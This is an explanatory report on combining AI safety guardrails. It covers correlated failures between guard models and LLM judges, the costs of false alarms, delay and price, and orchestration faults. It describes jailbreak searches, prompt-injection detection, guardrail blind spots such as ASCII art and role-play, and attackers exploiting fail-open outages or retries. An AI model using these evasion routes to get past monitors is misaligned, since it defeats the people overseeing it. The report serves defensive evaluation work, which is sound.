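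In a hypothetical example, 80% of harmful messages are easy to detect and 20% are hard. Each of two guardrails misses 2% of the easy messages and 42% of the hard ones, so its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42% = 10%. If their errors are independent within each group, 0.04% of the easy messages and 17.6% of the hard ones get past both guardrails, or 3.6% of all harmful messages. This is more than three times the 1% obtained by multiplying the two overall miss rates, and φ is 0.28 even though neither guardrail influences the other. In general, the joint miss rate of two such guardrails is the square of their individual miss rate plus the variance of the miss probability across messages.

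Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to versions that teams develop in different ways, so different inputs may be hard for each version. If each guardrail in the example has its own hard group, again 20% of the messages, and the two groups don't overlap, each guardrail still misses 10%. Together they miss only 0.36%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

A second provider's guardrail is most useful if it fails on different messages from the first. But the prompts that got past at least seven of the ten guard models in Young's study seem to be hard for guard models in general.

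### Antivirus engines as a precedent

Researchers could study this question with antivirus engines years before anyone built a guard model, because many companies make engines that should all recognise the same threats. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) tested 32 engines on 1,599 malware samples that a network of decoy computers had collected in 2008. Every engine examined each sample once a day for up to 30 days, for up to 47,970 tests per engine. The researchers dropped six engines that missed more than a tenth of their tests, since nobody would choose such a product, and examined every combination of the other 26.

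No single engine caught every sample every day. But when a sample counted as caught if at least one engine in a group detected it, 80 of the 325 pairs (almost 25%) and 1,353 of the 2,600 groups of three (52%) caught every sample every day. No sample fooled more than 14 engines on the same day. The engines also differed in how soon they recognised new malware, so a user with several engines is exposed only until the fastest company responds.

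*Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), a second analysis of the same data, found that some malware was hard for every set of engines to detect. Three quarters of the samples almost never got past the ten best engines, but the hardest sample did at least half the time. Majority voting also lost much of the gain from combining engines. When two engines had to agree, only 119 of the 2,600 groups of three (4.6%) caught every sample.

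Even in the successful pairs, the engines' errors were on average far from independent. Among the 15 best engines, each of which missed under 1% of its tests, the average pair had about a tenth of the average single engine's miss rate. If the errors had been independent, the improvement would have been more than a hundredfold. Removing the weakest engine from the pool sometimes made the average pair worse because, as Bishop and colleagues conclude, the benefit of pairing depends on how much the engines differ in detection.

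The researchers had no harmless files, so they couldn't measure how many false alarms the extra engines added. Combining guard models may also help less than combining these engines did. The engines looked for known signatures, so a company missed a sample if it had not yet added the signature, even if its competitors had. Guard models have to judge the meaning of a text, and many of them share a base model or training data, which could lead them to miss the same inputs.

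### One rule layer and four judges

Yang published the most direct test of the multiplication argument in October 2026. It covers 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a cloud account. Of these, 560 are labeled as actions to block, 180 as deserving a warning and 379 as harmless. The misses below are all among the 560 actions labeled to block.

Five guardrails judged every action. One was a rule layer of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, a checker for agent actions that Yang also developed. The other four were general chat models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Each guardrail could answer allow, warn, block or review, where "review" passes the decision to a person.

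Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. Multiplying those rates predicts that 1.1% would get past both, but 5.2% did (29 of 560). By the formula above, their φ is about 0.43. The rule layer alone missed slightly more (13.4%), but only 1.3% (7 of 560) got past both it and Opus, close to the 1.4% that multiplication predicts.

To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of fully independent guardrails, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would let through as much as the real stack does:

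n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For two guardrails, that is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. For the rule layer and Opus, g is 0.119 and n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119, or about 2.1. The two judges are worth little more than one guardrail, while the mixed pair is worth the full two.

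Two guardrails that fail on exactly the same actions score 1. If their miss rates differ, even complete overlap gives a score above 1, so Yang reports the minimum possible score next to each result. The table shows selected stacks, counting a "review" verdict as a catch in the first pair of columns and as a miss in the second.

| Stack | Missed, review caught | Equivalent layers | Missed, review missed | Equivalent layers |
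|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 1.40 | 27 | 1.34 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rule layer and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

Four judges are equivalent to fewer than two independent layers. The second row also shows that the score does not measure how strong a stack is. When review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 and Opus together let only six actions through, but GPT-5.5 alone let through only eight. The pair would score 1.31 if they overlapped completely, so a score of 1.40 means that Opus added very little.

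Part of the overlap between judges comes from shared difficulty, as the theory predicts. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which other guardrails are used to measure it and how review is counted. The rest doesn't prove that the judges share a particular weakness. Yang looked for one by checking actions whose text disguised a command, and two judges missed these together less often than they missed other harmful actions.

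Yang found no correlation between the rule layer's errors and those of any judge, but could not establish that the errors were independent. There were few joint misses, and the two statistical tests Yang had specified before collecting the final verdicts were both inconclusive. The two kinds of pair differ clearly when all the actions are pooled, but their margins of error overlap when each of the three collections is analyzed separately.

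The pattern held when the model version changed, although the individual miss rates shifted. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 379 harmless ones. Yang repeated the test with Sonnet 4.6, which missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. In the repeat, counting review as a miss, pairs of judges still came to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and pairs that included the rule layer came to between 1.9 and 2.2. Yang ran the repeat partly because the service had switched models without a request to do so. Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5, and in most cases the only sign was a field in the log.

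### Judges from different vendors

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complements Anthropic's Claude judges only slightly better than they complement each other, which suggests that a guardrail's maker is not the main factor. When review is counted as a miss, the three pairs that combine GPT-5.5 with a Claude model come to between 1.34 and 1.44 layers, and the three pairs of Claude models to between 1.22 and 1.32. Even this small advantage is doubtful, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection, with much larger batches and no record of the exact model version.

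Yang therefore added a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, and recorded the model version on every call. On 431 harmful actions from two of the collections, DeepSeek's φ with the four other judges ranged from 0.40 to 0.50. Each of those pairs counted as 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairs of Claude models. The lowest of the four figures was for DeepSeek and GPT-5.5, which have different makers and different collection methods. DeepSeek paired with the rule layer counted as 1.83 layers. Yang cites earlier research with a similar result, in which language models from different vendors usually gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

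If review counts as a miss, the three Claude judges together let 32 harmful actions through. Adding GPT-5.5, a judge from a second vendor, would have stopped 13 of them. Adding the rule layer, a set of text patterns from a single researcher, would have stopped 28.

### A better guardrail that added nothing

Providers usually advertise how well their guardrails perform alone. To test whether that figure predicts what a guardrail adds to a stack, Yang extended the rule layer with a pack of patterns for cloud services. The pack cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But for every possible stack of three judges, the extended rule layer stopped exactly the same leaked actions as the original. In the collection of cloud-related actions, each of the four judges had already caught every harmful action that the rule layer caught only with the pack.

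By contrast, a crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions by itself but stopped two or three that each stack of three judges had let through. The full rule layer stopped between 17 and 28, depending on the stack, so lower accuracy is not itself an advantage. The pack is only one example, and other additions might catch actions that the judges miss, but it shows that a developer can pay for a more accurate guardrail and get no extra protection from the stack.

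### Rules on unfamiliar ground

The rule layer performed well only on the kinds of actions it was written for. It missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of two collections, one used to tune its rules and another that had prompted additions to them. In the remaining collection, which covers cloud identities, software supply chains and similar areas, it missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 52.9%. On actions like these, it would let through about half of what a partner guardrail misses, even if the two guardrails' errors were independent.

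This changed which stacks performed better. Yang compared stacks that combined a rule layer with a judge against stacks of two judges, counting review as a miss. The mixed stack did significantly better in all 12 comparisons on the collection that had prompted new rules, but did better in only one on the cloud collection.

All three collections come from Yang's own project, so the 558 short shell scripts from RedCode-Exec, another team's benchmark, are a useful check. Every guardrail missed most of them, with the rule layer missing 431 and the three Claude judges between 336 and 407 each. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs that included the rule layer scored between 0.43 and 0.49, and pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. Mixing methods still gave less overlap than mixing judges, but the advantage was much smaller than on Yang's collections,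 where the rule layer's pairs scored between 0.86 and 1.10.

### Counting on a human reviewer

GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other guardrail. It is easily the best judge if a person examines those actions and stops them, with a miss rate of 1.4%, but its miss rate is 9.8%, about the same as the others, if they go ahead unexamined.

Counting requests for review as catches reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of GPT-5.5. For instance, GPT-5.5 appeared to add 21 catches to the three Claude judges, almost as many as the rule layer's 22. Eight of the 21 were requests for review, so only 13 remain without a reviewer. The figures that exclude these requests are the relevant ones for a bank whose agent pays invoices overnight with nobody on duty.

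### Seven safeguards around one model

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026) examines a similar question about jailbreaks and reaches a less encouraging answer. Its stack has seven safeguards. A guard model with 8 billion parameters checks both the prompt and the answer. Two small classifiers (probes) read the protected model's internal activity, and two filters look for statistically odd text. The last two safeguards change how the model responds instead of returning a verdict. One adds an instruction that encourages refusal, and the other runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote.

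The researchers applied these safeguards to two older open models, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7b-chat. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran automated searches for prompts that get through, first against the unprotected model, then against each safeguard, and finally against the combined safeguards. They ran everything three times.

Most of the apparent correlation between safeguards' failures also appears when no safeguard is in place, so it is weak evidence of shared blind spots. On Vicuna, two separate searches against the unprotected model succeeded on much the same requests, with a φ of 0.62. The φ between pairs of safeguards ran from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model, whose results hardly vary because it blocks nearly everything. No pair exceeded the unprotected level by more than 0.026, while the three estimates of that level differed from each other by up to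 0.094.

Much of the association between safeguards is again explained by difficulty, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for difficulty removed 71% of the association on Vicuna and 34% on Llama-2, but the searches on Llama-2 succeeded so rarely that the comparison with the unprotected model was not very informative.

The table shows how often the searches succeeded. The predicted figure for a stack is the share of requests that got through all of its guardrails when the researchers tested each guardrail separately.

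| | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 15% |
| Best of the six without the guard model | 65% | 5% |
| Those six together, predicted | 47% | 1% |
| Those six together, measured | 57% | 6% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 1% |
| All seven together, measured | 2% | 0% |

On Vicuna, the six weaker safeguards together allowed an attack success rate of 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. This was still ten points higher than predicted. Multiplying the six individual rates would have given an even lower prediction, about 14%, which shows that this shortcut is misleading when most safeguards in a stack do almost nothing. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member.

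The paper attributes the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the combined safeguards. Chance in the searches probably accounts for part of it. By the formula above, two searches against the unprotected model, each succeeding on 74% of requests with a φ of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%. Combining separate runs this way therefore predicts an improvement even with no safeguards. Comparing 57% with the best single safeguard's 65% avoids this problem and better shows what the five extra safeguards contributed.

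The guard model provided nearly all of the full stack's protection. It reduced the success rate on Vicuna to 3% by itself, and the full stack's 2% is too close to that to be a meaningful improvement. A second kind of search, with about a thirtieth of the budget, succeeded on 22% of requests against the unprotected model and still succeeded on 19% against the guard model. The instruction that encourages refusal, which had made no difference to the first kind of search, limited the second to 7%. A developer who had tested with only one kind of search would have picked the wrong safeguard for the other.

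The researchers also ran each safeguard on 800 prompts pooled from all the searches on Vicuna. Four of the seven safeguards passed nearly all the prompts unchanged. Two of those four blocked nothing, so their φ with each other was exactly 1, the same as their φ with having no safeguard. A high correlation may therefore mean simply that both guardrails are set too leniently to react. A high block rate can also mislead, because the model may refuse the same prompts without help. One probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts on Llama-2, but the model itself would have refused nearly all of those anyway.

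### Harmless requests in the assembled stack

The same stack refused most harmless prompts. On a set of 100, unprotected Vicuna refused 8%. The guard model raised that to 26%, and the instruction that encourages refusal raised it to 39%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested the safeguards separately and found that 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them, so the stack should also have refused 60%, but it refused 83%. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, it refused 398.

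Random variation in the searches can't explain this gap, because the harmless prompts didn't come from a search. The stack refused 23 harmless prompts that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives or how it answers, so the others check different text than they did when they ran alone.

Shared errors can be useful when the errors are refusals of harmless prompts. The seven safeguards refused many of the same harmless prompts, so the separate tests predicted a combined refusal rate of 60%, rather than the 81% expected if the safeguards had refused independently. However, this advantage disappeared when the safeguards were assembled.

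Stacked guardrails that only read a text and return a verdict don't have this problem, because they can't affect one another. The problem can arise when one guardrail masks or rewrites the text before another reads it.

### Method of detection and maker

The two studies agree that developers can't multiply guardrails' separate miss rates to get a combined rate, and that the difficulty of the inputs explains a good part of why guardrails fail together. They seem to disagree about whether combining different methods helps. In Yang's tests, text patterns and language models made largely unrelated errors. The safeguards around Vicuna also used very different methods, yet most combinations brought little or no improvement.

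The most likely reason is that most of the safeguards around Vicuna stopped so few prompts that combining different ones couldn't help. Yang's rule layer, by contrast, caught 87% of harmful actions by itself, but it lost most of its value to the stack on cloud-related actions that it had no rules for. A second guardrail seems to help only if it detects harm differently from the first and performs well on the traffic in question.

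The evidence so far suggests that using different detection methods may matter more than using different providers. Chat models from three vendors made many of the same errors, but a list of patterns did not. For the bank, this would favour pairing a language-model judge with a well-maintained set of rules over paying for a second judge from another company. However, the evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one researcher, one rule layer and one way of prompting the judges, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* doesn't compare providers. The actions Yang tested also came from fixed collections, and an adversary who targets the whole stack can succeed more often than averages over such collections suggest.

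Neither study tests a pool of commercial and open guardrails in normal use. Yang's judges are all general chat models, and the other study has only one guard model. Many of the guardrails developers combine, such as PromptGuard 2, Llama Guard and hosted moderation services, fall somewhere between a text pattern and a chat model. Two guard models from different companies might share as many failures as two chat models do, especially if both companies started from the same base model. A small classifier and a chat model might share fewer, which fits Liu's results for Sheltron and a general model acting as a judge.

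## What does each added guardrail cost in wrongly blocked requests, delay and money?

Under the any-block rule, a false alarm from any one guardrail is enough to block a harmless request. Suppose the bank runs five guardrails, each flagging 2% of harmless requests. If all five flag the same requests, the stack blocks 2%. If no two flag the same request, it blocks 10%. If they err independently, a harmless request gets past all five with a probability of 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the stack blocks the other 9.6%. This is close to the 10% sum because independent false alarms rarely coincide at rates this low.

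The 10% ceiling assumes that the guardrails only read the text. If some safeguards change the text, a stack can exceed its ceiling. For example, the seven-safeguard stack refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from separate tests.

### A day of one million requests

Even a false-alarm rate of a few percent can block many legitimate requests, because harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose the bank's chatbot receives one million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The table uses invented rates to compare one guardrail with a stack of five. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests caught, or 100% minus the miss rate.

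| | One guardrail | Stack of five |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 98% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 9.6% |
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 980 |
| Harmful requests let through | 100 | 20 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | 95,904 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 4.3% | 1.0% |

The stack cuts the number of harmful requests that get through from 100 to 20, which may matter a lot if each one could empty an account. It also blocks about 76,000 more legitimate requests, or roughly 950 for each additional harmful request it stops.

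A customer's risk of being wrongly blocked is higher than these percentages because a conversation has many messages. If every message has the same independent risk, a customer who sends ten harmless messages has an 18% chance of at least one wrong block with the single guardrail and a 64% chance with the stack. In practice, some customers would probably be blocked much more often than others. Someone reporting a stolen card uses many of the same words as a thief, and might be blocked repeatedly while most customers are never blocked.

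The bank could have people check the flags. At 30 seconds per flag, this would take about 174 hours of work a day for the single guardrail and about 807 for the stack. Reviewers would find one harmful request in every 23 flags from the single guardrail, compared with one in 99 from the stack. With so many false alarms from the stack, they may well stop reading the flags carefully.

These results depend heavily on how common harmful requests are. If attackers sent 10% of the traffic, 83% of the single guardrail's blocks would be correct, compared with 53% of the stack's. For ordinary traffic like the bank's, a guardrail that catches 900 harmful requests needs a false-alarm rate below about 0.09% for more than half of its blocks to be correct.

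### More safety from the same model, at a price

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar and colleagues hypothesized that any attempt to let less harm through must make the application's answers less useful, block more harmless content or add delay. They tested this by running 22 configurations on five collections of attacks and five of mostly ordinary or harmless prompts. Five configurations were open-source guardrails, five were hosted services, and the other twelve used the four general models as judges, each with three different instructions.

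Azure Content Safety is again the clearest example. It scored a perfect 1.000 on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, but 0.010 on SAGE, a collection of attacks. A guardrail that flags almost nothing would get similar scores.

Changing only the instructions to one model shows the trade-off more directly. Going from the shortest instruction to the longest raised Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on a set of jailbreaks from 0.778 to 0.895, but lowered its score on PHTest from 0.963 to 0.821 and increased the time per prompt from about half a second to almost two seconds. Longer instructions didn't always improve safety. The same change made Mistral Large several times slower, at almost nine seconds per prompt, and lowered its scores on both PHTest and a set of advanced jailbreaks.

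The hypothesis is less convincing as a rule for choosing between products, since one guardrail can be more accurate than another. GPT-4o with the short instruction scored higher than OpenAI's moderation service on all five sets of attacks. On the harmless prompts, it either beat the service or scored within 0.003 of it. It was slower, though, taking about one second compared with 0.3.

The study reports no prices and no separate false-alarm rates, so a developer can't use its figures for the kind of calculation above.

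### What BELLS-O measured

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, supply most of the missing figures. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers, and none of the three sells a guardrail. Some of the systems were specialised guardrails, such as Llama Guard 4 and Lakera Guard. The rest were general models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. For each system, the researchers aimed to report detection, false alarms, delay and price. Most systems took only some of the tests, which covered these tasks:

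- Input moderation used 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones.
- Output moderation used 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless pairs of prompts and answers.
- Jailbreak detection used about 19,000 prompts from four collections, with harmful requests disguised by methods such as role-play, codes and rare languages.
- Prompt-injection detection used 2,228 prompts from two public collections.

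The table shows selected results for input moderation. Delays are averages for one prompt at a time. For models the researchers ran themselves, the price is the cost of renting a graphics processor while the model runs.

| System | Type | Detection | False alarms | Delay | Price per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
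| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.03 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
| OpenAI moderation | Specialised | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 s | Free |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Specialised | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s | $0.02 |

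The top three models on output moderation were Ministral 3B, which detected 96.1% of harmful answers, Qwen3Guard (95.8%) and GPT-5.2 (95.4%). These differences are too small to be statistically significant. Ministral also flagged 6.9% of the harmless answers, while the other two flagged none. GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds, compared with 0.13 for Qwen3Guard.

Unlike in the earlier study, the best small specialised models match the best general ones at detecting plain harmful content. Specialised models as a class are also about five times faster, so developers no longer have to use a slow judge to detect this content well.

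Jailbreaks are still a harder choice. The delays and prices in this table are averages over all the jailbreak and injection prompts.

| System | Jailbreaks detected | False alarms | Injections detected | False alarms | Delay | Price per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95% | 82% | 96% | 14% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 16% | 66% | 2% | 1.25 s | $1.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 15% | 69% | 3% | 2.46 s | $0.14 |
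| GPT-5 mini | 82% | 8% | 46% | 2% | 0.95 s | $0.11 |
| PIGuard | 73% | 59% | 92% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $0.07 |

The high false-alarm rates for jailbreaks come from tests in which the harmless prompts were innocent requests written like jailbreaks, such as an everyday question inside an elaborate role-play. Waibl and colleagues counted these as harmless because their test is about the intent of a request. A developer who wants to block every jailbreak attempt, whatever it asks for, would count many of those flags as correct. Few bank customers write this way, so Lakera Guard's 20% false-alarm rate on plain prompts is a better guide to what they would experience than its 82% here. Both figures come from its default policy.

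The injection results also cover a narrow range of conditions. The general models were told to look for harm, and might have done better if told to look for injections. PIGuard's 92% came from typed prompts. BELLS-O includes no agents, and in Liu's tests PIGuard did far worse on AgentDojo's tool results.

Even the best false-alarm rates are quite uncertain. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but its true rate could still be as high as 1.3%, which for the bank would mean up to 13,000 wrong blocks a day. BELLS-O also left borderline prompts out of its moderation tests, so its prompts are easier than PHTest's. Its low rates therefore don't refute the earlier finding that guardrails wrongly flag harmless prompts containing alarming words.

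Some systems may have scored higher or lower in these tests than they would for a buyer. Ministral 3B led an early run with about 97%, which looked suspicious because an uncensored model, also based on a Mistral model, had written many of the test prompts. After the researchers had other models rephrase those prompts, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 10 points more accurate with a longer instruction than with the short one used for the results.

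### Where individual systems were blind

An average can hide a category that a guardrail barely detects. Waibl and colleagues call a category a blind spot if a system's detection rate there is at least 20 points below its overall rate, and they found 30 blind spots. The table shows some from the input test. Azure's figures come from a single run.

| System | Category | Detection in the category | Overall detection |
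|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | Cyberattacks | 7% | 53% |
| Azure Content Safety | Privacy | 13% | 53% |
| OpenAI moderation | Manipulation, including scams and fraud | 38% | 74% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Hate speech | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Self-harm | 38% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Hate speech | 64% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | Self-harm | 67% | 90% |

Each category has about 100 harmful prompts, so these rates have a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. The largest gaps are much too wide to be due to chance.

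The best argument in BELLS-O for adding a second guardrail is that it can catch what the first one misses. Azure detected 90% of both hate speech and self-harm, the two categories where GPT-5.2 was weak. Under the any-block rule, the pair would catch at least 90% of each and, on these figures, flag at most 2% of harmless prompts. But Qwen3Guard alone detected 85% of hate speech and 91% of self-harm with no false alarms. A developer with a weak guardrail therefore has reason to compare the false alarms, delay and expense of adding a second one with those of switching.

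Of the 19 systems tested, 17 detected fewer than half of the attacks written in ASCII art, which forms large letters out of keyboard characters. PIGuard and LLM Guard caught nearly all of them, but also flagged 88% and 100%, respectively, of the harmless requests written the same way. Adding either system to a stack would in effect ban ASCII art, which would probably be acceptable for a bank but would not be for a drawing application. A simple rule that detects ASCII art might block it as effectively, with fewer false alarms on other requests.

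### Delay with three guardrails

Suppose the bank checks each message with Qwen3Guard, Lakera Guard and gpt-oss-120b, which took 0.19, 0.21 and 0.72 seconds in BELLS-O's input test. Running them one after another would take 1.12 seconds. Running them in parallel would take about 0.72 seconds, the time of the slowest guardrail. Dropping gpt-oss-120b would cut the parallel wait to 0.21 seconds, but dropping either of the others would not shorten it. Qwen3Guard's time excludes network delay because the researchers ran it locally, so calling it over a network would take slightly longer.

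When guardrails run in parallel, their individual average delays understate how long customers wait. Suppose each of three guardrails answers in 0.2 seconds on 95% of requests and in one second on the other 5%, for an average of 0.24 seconds. A customer waits one second if any of the three is slow. If the slowdowns are independent, this happens on 14.3% of requests, and the average wait rises to 0.31 seconds. Each guardrail added in parallel makes a slow response more likely, just as it makes a false alarm more likely under the any-block rule.

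A cascade can spare most customers the slowest check. If the bank ran the two fast guardrails in parallel and sent only the most doubtful tenth of messages to gpt-oss-120b, the average wait would be 0.28 seconds, though customers in that tenth would wait 0.93 seconds. The bank could also let its chatbot start generating an answer while the input checks run, and discard the answer if a check flags the message. Customers would hardly notice the checks, but the bank would pay for the discarded answers and would have to stop the chatbot from making payments until the checks finished.

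Output checks can delay an answer by much more than the time they take to run, because holding an answer back for checking prevents streaming. Suppose the chatbot starts to show its answer after half a second and finishes writing after eight. If the bank holds the whole answer back for Qwen3Guard, which took 0.13 seconds on outputs, the customer sees nothing for 8.13 seconds instead of half a second.

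The same three guardrails show why a developer should look at errors before delay. BELLS-O's separate results for each guardrail imply that the stack would detect at least 94.9% of harmful prompts and flag between 20.3% and 20.6% of harmless ones. Lakera Guard would cause almost all of those false alarms, yet adding it to the other two could raise detection by at most five percentage points. If the bank replaced Lakera Guard with WildGuard, which detected 92.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 0.3% of harmless ones in 0.17 seconds, the stack would flag at most 0.6% of harmless prompts.

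### What a stack costs to run

Prices depend at least as much on how the bank runs a guardrail as on which one it picks. At BELLS-O's rates, checking a million short prompts would cost about $490 with GPT-5.2, $64 with gpt-oss-120b and $129 with Qwen3Guard. The Qwen3Guard figure assumes a graphics processor rented at $2.39 an hour handles one prompt at a time. When the researchers ran Qwen3Guard on a cheaper processor in batches of 512, the price fell to about $4 per million prompts, but each request in a batch has to wait for the whole batch.

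Small applications can't count on this saving. An application with 10,000 requests a day would pay about $5 a day to use GPT-5.2, whereas reserving one of the more expensive processors for a day costs about $57, even if it is idle most of the time. Several small guardrails may be able to share a processor, though, so adding a second wouldn't necessarily double the bill.

Checks that call a language model also use more tokens, the units by which most providers charge. zihaoliu's *Quantifying the Safety Tax* reports an average of 1,084 tokens per request with NeMo Guardrails, compared with 656 without it. Token use rose 65% because every request needed an input check and an output check as well as an answer, but the added delay was negligible. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the extra tokens would cost $428 for the bank's million requests.

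Human review costs far more than any of these amounts. In the million-request example, reviewing the stack's flags took 633 more hours a day than reviewing the single guardrail's. At $20 an hour, that adds over $12,000 a day, so a free guardrail can be the most expensive part of a stack if it raises many false alarms.

Decision models, a newer kind of classifier, may lower both the price and the delay. They read a text together with a question and return a probability for each possible answer, without generating any text. One example is Jev, which TypeSafe AI opened to early users on 15 September 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*, TypeSafe AI reports answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds and charges $0.042 per million input tokens. At that price, a thousand messages of 200 tokens each would cost less than a cent. Red Hat compares Jev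 with its own guardrails on safety performance, cost and delay in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026).

### Lowering the cost

The most direct way to reduce false alarms is to have each guardrail flag less, but it will then miss more. In Waibl and colleagues' test, switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode would have lowered detection on inputs from 94.9% to 82.3%. The switch could not have reduced false alarms there, because strict mode raised none on the harmless prompts, but it might reduce them on harder prompts.

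Demanding near-certainty can greatly reduce how much a guardrail catches. Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* describes a test of 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails, modelled on attacks and on legitimate messages that resemble them. Abnormal sells email security, so a false alarm there hides a message that a customer may need. When the company required 99% of each model's flags to be right, most of the models caught only a small fraction of the attacks. OpenAI's decision model was an exception, and its price was low. Tech Trenches describes a test of Jev with a similar pattern. On 1,105 cases of prompt injection, the verdicts in which the model had at least 90% confidence were all correct, but they covered only 41% of the cases, so the developer still has to decide what to do with the rest.

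Narrower questions may reduce false alarms without such a large loss. In the same test, an engineer used Jev to screen 130 computer commands for danger. Splitting one vague question into several specific ones and combining the answers in code cut the false-alarm rate from 14.5% to 1.8%. The engineer wrote the commands by hand, so the gain may not carry over to other traffic, and nobody ran the same code with an ordinary classifier for comparison.

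The bank can ask the customer to rephrase a flagged message instead of refusing it. An honest customer then loses a few seconds rather than the whole conversation, but an attacker gets another try and learns which wording failed. If a stack catches 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and one who learns from each failure should do better. Limiting retries would help. Asking the customer to rephrase also doesn't work when the flagged text is in an attached invoice, because the customer didn't write it.

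Masking works well for personal data. Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI applications, recommends it over blocking in its documentation because the user still gets an answer and the sensitive text never reaches the model. A false alarm then removes only one detail instead of blocking the whole request. That detail may matter, though. If a detector mistakes a 16-digit invoice reference for a card number, the chatbot can't look up the invoice. Masking also doesn't work for requests that are harmful as a whole, such as one for help with forging cheques, because there is no particular stretch of text to remove.

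The bank can also let some guardrails record their results without acting on them. These guardrails can run after the customer has received the answer, so they add no delay and block nobody. They still cost money to run, and their false alarms take up reviewers' time if anyone reads the log. Most importantly, they can't stop harm before it happens. That may be acceptable for insults, where staff can read the log the next morning and close an abusive account, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover by then.

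## What can go wrong in the software that combines guardrails?

A stack of guardrails can fail even if every guardrail in it classifies perfectly. The connecting software may never send the text to a guardrail, or it may lose or misread the verdict. Each added guardrail makes these faults more likely because it brings another adapter, another network connection and another company's release schedule.

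### When a guardrail does not answer

A hosted guardrail may be down or slow, or it may reject a request because the developer has exceeded the rate limit, the maximum number of requests the provider accepts in a given time. The orchestrator then has to either let the content through without that check (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

Suppose the bank uses four hosted guardrails, each available 99.9% of the time. If outages are independent, all four are up 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% of the time, so at least one is down for about 35 hours a year, compared with just under nine for a single service. If all four always went down together, for instance because they shared a data centre, the total would also be just under nine hours.

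With one million requests a day, a fail-closed stack would refuse about 4,000 on an average day. A single guardrail with a 2% false-alarm rate wrongly blocks five times as many, but outages are concentrated in time, so the chatbot might stop working for a whole afternoon. A fail-open stack would process the same 4,000 requests with at least one check missing. If 1,000 of the million requests are harmful, about four of those 4,000 would be, and the remaining guardrails may still catch them.

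These averages understate the risk of failing open, because an attacker can wait for an outage or cause one by sending enough messages to use up the bank's rate limit. Shared outages are the worst case for a fail-open stack because they remove every guardrail at once.

The bank could fail open for questions about opening hours and fail closed for payments, but it would then have to maintain two configurations. It could also retry the call or switch to a backup guardrail, but the customer would wait longer and the bank would have another threshold to maintain.

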